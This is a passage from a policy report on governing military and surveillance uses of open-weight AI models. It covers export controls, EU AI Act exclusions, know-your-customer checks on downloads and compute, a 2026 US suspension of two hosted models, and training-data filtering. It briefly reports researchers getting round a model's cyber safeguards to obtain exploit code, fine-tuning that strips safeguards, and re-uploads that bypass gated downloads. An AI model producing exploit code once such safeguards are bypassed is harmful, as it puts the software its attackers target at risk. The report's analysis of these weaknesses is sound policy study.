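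Restricting technical help is useful when the buyer lacks the skills to set up a model itself. A small police force, for example, may need someone to connect a model to its cameras and databases. China's army doesn't need American help because it can hire many capable Chinese companies. The people behind the Peer Review tool got help from ChatGPT, an American product, but they could have used a local model instead.

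Sellers of finished systems have contracts, staff and bank accounts, which makes them much easier to hold responsible. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of FinFisher, a spyware company that had already gone out of business, with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. The case shows that a European government can find and prosecute the seller of a surveillance system, though it didn't test the catch-all rules because FinFisher's product was on the control list.

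*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China's approach as giving the weights away and selling the technology around them, much as Huawei did with telecoms equipment. When a foreign police force buys such a package from a Chinese company, the government that can block the sale is China's, and it may well approve.

Hardware gives the United States more influence, because American companies design many of the best AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists special end-use rules for cameras, microprocessors and supercomputers. But even a complete ban does not keep out every chip. Section 744.21 of the Export Administration Regulations covers every item subject to those regulations if it is for Russia's armed forces, yet Ukraine found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in a Russian V2U drone in 2025.

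Chip controls are also less effective against small models. They can make it expensive to run the largest DeepSeek models for thousands of users, and a Chinese military laboratory's request for sixteen banned H100 chips suggests that some buyers still want American hardware. But an 8-billion-parameter model can run on a laptop, so chip controls can hardly stop a police force from using one.

The known cases therefore support the first half of Khawam's argument better than the second. ChatBIT's developers needed only weights that were already available. A Chinese army unit that hires a Chinese company to install DeepSeek doesn't import a model, a service or a finished system, so a foreign government can control only the hardware. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) observes that most of the capable open models are now Chinese, which makes cases like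 this one more likely.

Chokepoints should work better against a customer that can't build its own system, such as a police force in a poorer country that buys from a European or American firm. Few of the documented cases involve such a customer, perhaps partly because researchers have read thousands of Chinese tenders and far fewer from elsewhere.

Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Even if that is right, the controls could still delay a particular buyer or make a repressive system more expensive. A government also doesn't need to lead the world in AI to keep its own companies out of a foreign surveillance programme.

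Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* in July that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, and that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models. Neither step would withdraw models that are already public.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Export rules don't apply to an army that builds a system at home, but the laws of war do. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies or develops any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", as well as when it buys one. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States isn't, but the Pentagon has its own policy of reviewing weapons.

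If an army retrains a YOLO detector to find tanks and puts it on an attack drone, the drone needs a review. The review should cover how often the detector mistakes a bus or an ambulance for a tank in the places and weather where the army plans to use it. Retraining the detector on new pictures may change its errors, so the army may have to review the drone again.

Open weights make this review easier in some ways. Reviewers can test the exact version the drone will carry as often as they like, and a supplier can't change it without telling them, as it could with a hosted model. However, most open-weight releases don't include the training data, so reviewers may not know why the model makes a particular mistake or which unusual scenes it wasn't trained on.

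Many military uses of language models fall outside Article 36 or are borderline cases. A tool that translates intercepted messages is probably not a weapon. If it picks out names that go onto a target list, it is arguably part of a method of warfare, and governments disagree on how far the review duty extends to such software.

Article 36 is also a poor tracking tool. Each state reviews its own weapons without outside inspection and doesn't have to publish the results. Reviewers might record that a drone runs an open model, but nobody outside the ministry would normally find out.

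### UN talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade. Most of the work is done in Geneva by a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. The group's current mandate runs from 2024 to 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a SIPRI Yearbook chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026). The group is supposed to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, without deciding in advance whether the agreement would be legally binding.

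Support has grown for banning autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest. Governments still disagree about which weapons belong in each group and how to define an autonomous weapon. In 2025, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition, while most other governments wanted to drop it because a weapon can also injure people or destroy property.

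Another disagreement would affect drones that run open detectors. India, Japan and Singapore want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover only weapons that identify possible targets, select one and attack it, all without a human. Most states think selecting a target includes identifying it, and worry that listing identification separately would exclude too many weapons. Under either definition, a drone is probably not an autonomous weapon if its detector draws boxes around possible targets and a soldier chooses which one to attack. The Russian V2U, which can select targets by itself, probably is. Neither classification depends on whether the army downloaded the detector or trained its own.

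By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate an agreement based on the group's draft, while others thought existing law was sufficient. Bruun and colleagues were unsure whether the group could agree by the end of its mandate. The group works by consensus, so a single opponent can block a result. The General Assembly in New York can decide by majority. Its consultations in May 2025 drew 96 states, which could also discuss police use of such weapons there. Most governments still preferred to keep the main talks in Geneva.

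International discussion of military AI other than autonomous weapons is less developed. The UN General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on it in 2026. REAIM, a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, held a summit in Spain in February 2026. There, 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed a declaration, but the United States and China did not.

Even a successful treaty might do little about open models. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, note that the Geneva talks and the REAIM summits have concentrated on AI that armed forces develop, while the negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology, left out military use. Neither discussion covers a civilian model that an army downloads and adapts.

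Acen (2025), in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, makes a similar complaint and suggests that the REAIM summits develop voluntary disclosure by governments and early warnings of suspicious military uses. Disclosure would help with armies that are already fairly open, but an army that wants to hide a project can leave it out.

### The EU AI Act and its exclusions

The EU's AI Act is much more specific about surveillance than any of these international rules. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, for example by matching faces from street cameras against a watch list as people walk past. The ban has exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. To use an exception, police need a national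 law that allows it and, normally, prior permission from a court or an independent authority.

The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or camera footage, using biometric data to infer people's political opinions or race, and predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality. Companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. The Act's exemptions for open-source AI don't cover banned practices, so a police force that downloads an open model must still follow the rule on street cameras.

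Many uses of open models fall outside the bans because they don't identify anyone. An officer who asks a vision-language model to find "a man with a red rucksack" is searching by appearance, without matching a face to a name. The real-time ban also doesn't cover identifying people in recorded footage, but the Act classes this as high-risk and imposes duties on record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay them.

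The largest exclusion is for AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It depends on the purpose, not the type of organisation, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. If a police force later uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. But the line between national security and policing is often unclear, and governments have considerable influence over where it falls. An interior ministry that describes monitoring activists as counter-extremism work for its intelligence service could at least argue that the Act doesn't apply.

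The Act also does little to restrict exports. It covers companies that put AI on the EU market, people who use AI in the EU, and some foreign systems whose output people use there. A European company can therefore build a system that European police are banned from using and sell it abroad without breaching the Act. Amnesty International criticised the EU for leaving out a ban on such exports.

### A camera system for a foreign police force

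Suppose a Dutch company downloads Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, fine-tunes it on street footage, and sells the result to a police force in a non-EU country that is not under an arms embargo. Officers can type "people carrying banners" to find such people across hundreds of cameras. The table compares this sale with two cases in which the police build the same system themselves, so there is no seller.

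| Step | Dutch company sells to foreign police | Foreign police build it | Police in the EU build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Apache 2.0 licence; no export control | The same | The same |
| Adaptation | EU data protection law; the AI Act's ban on scraping faces | The country's own law | EU data protection law for police; the AI Act |
| Sale | EU dual-use regulation, Article 5, if the system qualifies | No sale | No sale |
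| Operation | The buyer's own law | The country's own law | The AI Act and national law |

The Dutch company has to follow EU data protection law while it trains the model, even if the people in the footage live abroad. It could reduce this burden by having the buyer, the police, do the training and handle the footage.

The sale is the only step at which anyone is likely to consider how the police will use the system. The Dutch authorities would first have to decide whether the system is a cyber-surveillance item. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines exclude ordinary cameras that film public places, but face or emotion recognition software for analysing stored video could count if its maker specially designed it for covert surveillance. A search tool that recognises banners rather than faces is further from that definition, and the company could argue that it designed the tool to find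 lost children and stolen cars.

If the tool does qualify, the company's duty to report the sale depends on what it knows. If a police officer at a product demonstration asked whether the system could find everyone who attended last month's protest, the company would have good reason to think the police may use it for repression. It would then have to tell the Dutch authorities, who could refuse a licence or attach conditions. But the authorities may never hear of the sale unless the company reports it, a competitor complains or an intelligence service notices.

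This kind of sale has a precedent. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that the French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, had won a contract in 2015 to supply face recognition equipment to Shanghai's Public Security Bureau. European export rules did not cover the technology at the time. Article 5 was part of the EU's response to such cases, but it focuses on covert surveillance, so it could still miss some of them.

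American rules would probably not apply to the Dutch company's software, since the base model is published, but they could apply to the computers it sells with the software. American chips generally remain subject to the EAR when a European company resells them, so a sale to China's national police could require a US licence for the hardware even if the Netherlands didn't require one for the model.

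The Dutch company still has some influence after the sale if the police depend on it for updates and repairs. Each new version is another export, which the authorities could block if evidence of abuse emerged. The existing version would keep running, but it might work less well as the police replace cameras and change their databases.

A foreign force that builds its own system has no seller or supplier who could report it or cut it off. It downloads the weights, trains the model on its own footage and runs it under its own country's law. If that law lets it monitor protesters, only a treaty or a domestic court could restrain it. Article 36 wouldn't help because a street camera isn't a weapon. Other governments could try to deny the force chips, but it may already own enough.

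An EU police force that builds the same system must comply with the AI Act as both maker and user. Judges, data protection authorities and the new market surveillance bodies can ask to see how it works. If the force adds live face matching, it must qualify for one of the exceptions. An intelligence agency in the same country could build an identical system exclusively for national security and remain outside the Act.

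## Know-your-customer checks on downloads, hosted models and computing power

Even a police force that builds its own system gets the weights from a website and may rent the computers that run them. Know-your-customer checks would require these suppliers to identify their customers, and sometimes to find out the intended use, before providing anything. The checks could also apply to companies that run hosted models. The idea comes from banking, but banks have much more control over their customers than download sites do.

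### How the checks work in banks

American banks must identify their customers under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the PATRIOT Act of 2001. Egan and Heim (2023) list banks' main duties in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*: verifying each customer's identity, finding out who ultimately owns corporate customers, checking risky customers more closely, monitoring accounts and reporting suspicious activity to the government.

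Know-your-customer checks require a customer, an identity that the supplier can verify, a continuing relationship and the power to cut off supply. A bank has all four. Its customers keep their money there and come back to move it, so a bank that learns something alarming about a customer can refuse later payments.

Even so, the system took a long time to work. Regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Customers then began splitting large sums into deposits below the $10,000 reporting limit. This practice, called structuring, later became a crime. Others used shell companies to hide their identities. In January 2024 the United States began requiring companies to disclose their real owners to the Treasury, but it exempted American companies in March 2025. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that in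 2022 American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion preventing financial crime.

### Registration and approval on Hugging Face

Developers who publish on Hugging Face can make users request access before downloading a model, a feature that Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* calls gated models. Developers must turn the feature on, and its default setting approves anyone who shares their contact details, without the kind of identity check a bank would do.

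The developer can also approve each request by hand. Access goes only to individual users, so a developer who approves one engineer at a company learns nothing about colleagues who copy the file. The developer can withdraw a user's access at any time, according to Hugging Face, but this only blocks future downloads.

Some developers reject applicants who ask for access to their models. Meta restricts access to SAM 3 and SAM 3.1, which find and outline objects in images and video and could be useful for analysing camera footage. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a rejected applicant gave the Harbin Institute of Technology as an affiliation and research on robots as the purpose. The institute has close ties to China's defence industry and has been on the US Entity List since 2020, so a cautious developer might well refuse such a request.

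Other refusals are harder to explain. *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access* came from a developer in China who wanted to make 3D characters, monsters and treasure chests and promised not to use the model for surveillance or military purposes. *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access* came from an independent researcher who wanted to label pictures of industrial materials. Both applicants may be honest, but an engineer working for an army could write the same requests. Meta could check an employer's name against a list, but it would struggle to verify what someone planned to do with the model. The posts come only from people who complained in public, so they don't show how often Meta's decisions are right.

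### The effect of a single re-upload

Anyone who gets access to a gated model can repost it where no approval is needed. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, one user was waiting for access to several Llama models, and another suggested downloading an ungated copy from Unsloth, a company that repackages models. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, someone whom Meta had refused got similar advice. Llama's licence allows people to redistribute the model if they pass on its terms, so they could offer these copies without breaking the rules.

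A developer could forbid redistribution, but the rule would then depend on every recipient. If each of *n* recipients has a probability *q* of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each recipient of a model's weights had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with fifty recipients and above 99.99% with ten thousand. The first LLaMA leaked even though Meta limited who could have it.

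Proposals for verified access would keep the number of recipients small. Özcan and colleagues want developers to match a model's openness to its demonstrated safety, and to restrict access when there is a credible threat of misuse. A developer might, for example, give a model to fifty laboratories that have signed a contract and agreed to inspections. Each laboratory would have a reputation and funding to lose, and a different watermark in each copy might help to trace a leak. This could suit a model that only researchers need, but not one that a developer wants millions of people to use. The developer would also have to give up publishing the weights.

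### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Hosted models give the supplier far more control, and in June 2026 the US government tried to use that control to stop foreigners from using two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

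Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report and sent Anthropic an order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately and barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, while its other models stayed online.

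The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that it made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the findings minor and reported that less capable models it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials were also worried about a China-linked group's access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern.

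On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which exempted a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered roughly 100 vetted American institutions, according to *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026).

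Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Under the terms listed in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

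Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, although it flags more harmless coding requests. The published terms don't require Anthropic to check its users' nationality. The government first excluded foreigners, then accepted better safeguards and more cooperation instead.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The order's legal basis was uncertain. According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, under the catch-all rule on military intelligence, allows a licence to be required by notice.

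That rule concerns a few countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country, so it applied equally to a Canadian hospital and Russia's military intelligence service. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign national" meant anyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident, as well as organisations incorporated abroad.

The government also had to treat the use of a model as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends questions to Anthropic's computers and gets answers, without ever receiving the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that using software remotely like this was not an export.

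The government could argue that foreign developers might use their access to distil the model. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that people can also reverse-engineer an ordinary program from its compiled form, yet the rules don't treat giving that form to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The government could also argue that an answer may itself contain controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon. This argument better supports restricting particular answers than banning every use of the model, which would also stop a foreigner from asking for a recipe.

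An American company with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubt existing law covers it.

Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for export controls, but those controls don't cover weights that a developer has published. The government's legal authority is therefore strongest over unpublished weights and weakest over ordinary users' access to hosted models, which doesn't give them the weights.

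### Blocking everyone, or only some people

Like a bank, Anthropic had users with accounts, many of them paid, and could cut those users off within hours. But it lacked a reliable record of one fact about each user.

An email address doesn't show a user's nationality. A payment card or an internet address may suggest where someone is, but it doesn't establish nationality either, since a French student in Boston has an American internet address. A company's ownership is easier to establish, because it often appears in public registers. Anthropic had barred companies with majority Chinese ownership since September 2025, without trying to find out the nationality of everyone who used its models.

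It is also easier to approve known customers than to identify everyone who should be excluded. Under the exemption of 26 June, the government named about 100 organisations and left each one responsible for its staff. This is practical for a specialised model such as Mythos 5, but approving each customer of a model with hundreds of millions of users would take a long time and exclude nearly everyone at first.

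Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Developers could ask for passports, as some banks do, but a passport doesn't show what its holder plans to do. An American contractor could pass a nationality check and then build a surveillance tool, while a nurse in Kenya who wanted help with a dosage chart would fail it.

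If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the government could have ordered Hugging Face to remove them on 12 June, but thousands of people might already have had copies, which would have kept working. Maldonado argues that a power to switch models off therefore applies fully only to hosted models, and that any required testing of open-weight models should happen before publication.

### Checks on people who rent computing power

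A user who already has the weights still needs computing power to run the model, and may rent it. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make cloud companies check customers who use enough computing power to train a leading AI model. They suggested setting the initial threshold at the amount used for models such as GPT-4, which they thought had cost about $50 million to train.

Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they already know roughly how many operations a customer has run. Under the proposal, a provider would get a warning when a customer reached, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before the customer crossed it, the provider would verify the company's registration, directors and owners, and ask for a general description of the project. It would compare the names with official lists and report high-risk customers. Customers who reached the threshold without passing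 the checks would lose access.

A customer could try the equivalent of structuring by splitting a job among several accounts or cloud companies. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this, perhaps with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies identify shared customers without revealing the rest. They acknowledge that American competition law might limit this sharing and that determined customers would still use shell companies.

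Their proposal covers training the most powerful models and explicitly excludes running a model. It would also have missed much of the training that matters here. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, and DeepSeek-V3's took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ by the rule of thumb for training. A threshold at GPT-4's level would have been six times too high to catch V3, even if DeepSeek had rented American chips.

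In January 2021 President Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to make companies that rent out computing infrastructure verify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were using American servers. The department published a draft rule in January 2024. Providers would have had to collect the names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses of foreign customers and their owners, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

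The department doesn't seem to have finalized the draft. The draft's identity check was much broader than Egan and Heim's because it had no large computing threshold. Under the draft, a foreign police force that rented a single American server under its own name would have appeared in the provider's records, but nobody would have had to ask which model it ran.

Later rules concentrated on chip buyers. Under a US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, companies seeking certain licences for advanced chips must show that the buyer will run "rigorous" checks against unauthorised remote use. They must also list remote users in China, Russia and six other places, and those whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

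### The November 2026 rule on data centres

The most ambitious American rule on remote computing took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies can't buy the best American chips, but many had rented time on them in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

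The rule avoids the legal problem of the June order by controlling chips instead of access. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

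*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule that requires data centres and chip sellers to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the government sees a greater risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Some American-owned buyers are exempt.

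"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The count covers a single data centre or several that work together as one. It seems to add up everything the centre provides to companies from the listed countries, so a small Chinese customer could fall within the rule if the centre also served many other companies from those countries.

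DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. A company using 760 similar chips, just under the threshold, could therefore train another V3 in about five months. The threshold is even less of an obstacle to running the model. A military laboratory that rented sixteen H100s, the number a Chinese army laboratory asked for in 2025, would be at about 2% of the threshold.

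Checking ownership can also take years. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. American investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began looking into it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Officials later visited its premises and interviewed a Chinese businesswoman connected with the company, but the criminal investigation was still under way in November 2026. A front company that rented twenty chips would attract much less attention than a customer as large and conspicuous as Megaspeed.

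### How much memory a model needs

Checks on cloud customers only matter to people who need a cloud. The main requirement for running a model is enough fast memory to hold its weights:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

A byte is 8 bits, and a gigabyte is a billion bytes. Developers usually publish weights at 8 or 16 bits each, and users can compress them to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality.

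| Weights | Example | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | Muse Glimmer 30B | 60 GB | 15 GB | One consumer graphics card with 24 GB |
| 70 billion | Llama 2 70B | 140 GB | 35 GB | Two such cards, or a laptop with 64 GB of shared memory |
| 671 billion | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | A server with eight 80 GB chips |
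| 1 trillion | Kimi K2 | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | The same server, with less room to spare |

In practice, the totals are somewhat higher. Common 4-bit formats keep some weights at greater precision, which is why the compressed 8-billion-weight Llama takes up about five gigabytes. The computer also needs working memory for the text it is processing, which grows with the length of the documents and the number of people using the model at once.

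Laptops can run increasingly useful models. In November 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) wrote about running a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on a laptop. Trillion-weight models need a server that costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Most individuals can't afford that, but it is comparable to the average value of the Chinese army AI contracts in CSET's study.

Adapting a model can be cheap as well. For ChatBIT's 13 billion weights and 100,000 records, assuming 500 tokens per record and one pass through the data, the training rule of thumb gives

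6 × 13 billion × 50 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do this in less than three hours. Training GPT-4 took about five million times as much computation.

### What a cloud company could notice

Whether a cloud company would see a military or surveillance project depends on the size of the job and whether the user rents the hardware.

| Use | Hardware | What a check could reveal |
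|---|---|---|
| Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 from scratch | About 2,000 chips for two months | The customer and the scale, if rented |
| Analysing live video from a whole city | Many chips, running all the time | The customer and a steady heavy load, if rented |
| Running a trillion-weight model for a ministry | One or more servers | The customer, if the ministry rents under its own name |
| Fine-tuning a small model on military records | One chip for a few hours | An order like thousands of others |
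| Labelling dissidents' posts with an 8-billion-weight model | A laptop | Nothing |
| Recognising targets from a drone | A small computer on board | Nothing |

Even for the jobs at the top of the table, the provider would learn more about the customer than about the use. It can see how many chips the customer uses, how they are connected and how long they run. Egan and Heim think these patterns may help distinguish training a model from running one. But the patterns don't show whether a city is counting cars or looking for demonstrators, and the provider would have to inspect the customer's code or data to find out.

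In some cases, the customer's name may be enough to alert the provider. If an internal security ministry tries to rent 200 chips, the provider can ask questions and refuse the ministry if it doesn't believe the answers. This works only when the ministry rents under its own name from a provider whose government wants to prevent the surveillance. Chinese police can use Chinese cloud companies, which may know who their customers are and have no reason to refuse them.

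These checks would not have caught the tool in the Peer Review case, which apparently used a small local Llama model. Its developer didn't need to register for the model or rent computing power to run it.

### Privacy, cost and mistaken refusals

The objections to these checks depend largely on where the threshold is. Egan and Heim expect their scheme to affect only a few customers of a few large cloud companies, which already negotiate contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Those companies would need a record of each customer's name, owner and chip hours, but wouldn't have to read anyone's data. For training the largest models, this is a good answer to worries about cost and privacy.

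Know-your-customer checks on computing power don't work for the military and surveillance uses discussed here. To catch a police force that sorts posts with a small model, a government would have to lower the threshold for checks until it covered ordinary businesses, students and hobbyists. The provider would then have to look at what customers were doing to learn their purpose. Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which hides customers' data from the provider, and hospitals and banks have good reasons to want it. The checks would therefore struggle to detect the end use of a small model while protecting customers' privacy.

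Records of who has downloaded or used a model can also endanger people. A journalist may run a model locally so that no company keeps a copy of a source's messages. If every download required a passport, a government could demand or steal the records to identify critics. Suppliers of hosted models already trade some privacy for the ability to investigate misuse. Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days with Fable 5 so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it admits that the policy has real downsides with customers.

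Mistaken refusals are the most visible drawback of these checks. After Meta rejected the developer who wanted to make treasure chests, the developer added a full name and a public project page, but Hugging Face doesn't let rejected users apply again. A fairer process would give reasons for refusals and allow appeals. It could also approve institutions, so that a university would vouch for its own researchers. These changes would take staff time, however, and a model developer that gives its model away earns nothing from the applicants it approves.

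The June shutdown cut off hospitals, companies and researchers that were using Fable 5, Maldonado notes. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected because the ban interfered with defensive work. Maldonado would have preferred a private warning and a fixed period for repairs, with a shutdown only if the repairs failed. That would have spared most users, but it would have left the model online while officials believed it was dangerous.

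Some customers concluded that they should depend less on hosted American models. Lawfare reports that Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open weights to "control their fate". Customers who follow that advice run models on computers where nobody else can check their identity or cut off service, as the supplier of a hosted model can.

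## Limiting the release itself, and whether substitutes defeat the limit

Customers can run a model out of its developer's sight only if they have the weights. A developer can try to leave dangerous abilities out of the model before releasing the weights, or withhold the weights for a few months or permanently. Neither approach requires anyone to track down users later. But users can alter a model to get around its built-in limits, and withholding weights makes little difference to someone who can get an equally good model elsewhere.

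### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), tested whether a developer can keep a model ignorant of a subject, in this case biology that could be relevant to weapons, by removing documents about it from the training data. Software searched every document for words from a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged the roughly 8% that contained more than a few. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded every flagged document. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the data for the last phase of training and restored those it classed as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

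The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They tested the models' knowledge about biological weapons indirectly, using fairly harmless questions written by experts. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46% on the original test, so they used a corrected version in which the model rated each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They showed no apparent loss in other subjects.

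Later training can weaken most safeguards that a developer adds to a finished model. The filtered models withstood training on up to about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power, since the dataset and test they used cost over $200,000 to make.

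That obstacle is much smaller for an army, which already has plenty of text about its own work. EdgeRunner AI's 1.6 million military records would exceed 300 million tokens if they averaged only 200 tokens each. The experiment also covered only one subject, fairly small models and multiple-choice questions, so its results are early evidence even for biology.

### Why translation is harder to remove than biology

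A model can learn an obscure fact about a virus only from the few documents that mention it, but it learns to translate and summarise from a large share of its training text. A developer who wanted a model that couldn't summarise a police file would have to remove so much of that text that the model couldn't summarise a medical file either. Image description has the same problem, because no separate set of pictures teaches a model to describe demonstrators but not shoppers.

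When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were not consistently harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. They didn't test translation or summarising, but examples of these abilities are at least as widespread in the training data as rudeness.

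Surveillance also requires little specialized knowledge from the model, because the user supplies the material. In another experiment, the filtered models did well on biology questions when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. This is a weakness in filtering meant to keep biology out of a model, but surveillance analysts normally supply the text anyway, as when they paste in an intercepted message and ask for a translation.

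One technique, applied after training, did stop models from using such passages by disrupting how they process a chosen subject, but no defence the researchers tested withstood every attack. A developer could in theory choose protests as the subject, but the model would then be useless to journalists covering protests and to the people organising them.

Filtering training data is more promising for removing narrow military knowledge, such as how to maintain a particular missile, but an army can add that knowledge back from its own manuals. A developer could also leave out Uyghur text to make a model worse at monitoring Uyghurs. Uyghur speakers would then lose a useful tool, and the Chinese state is already paying for its own models.

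*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 survey, sorts the technical safeguards for open models into five stages, from choosing the training data to monitoring after release. Özcan and colleagues want developers to invest in safeguards inside the model, but say these methods are at an early stage and technically demanding.

### Holding back the weights

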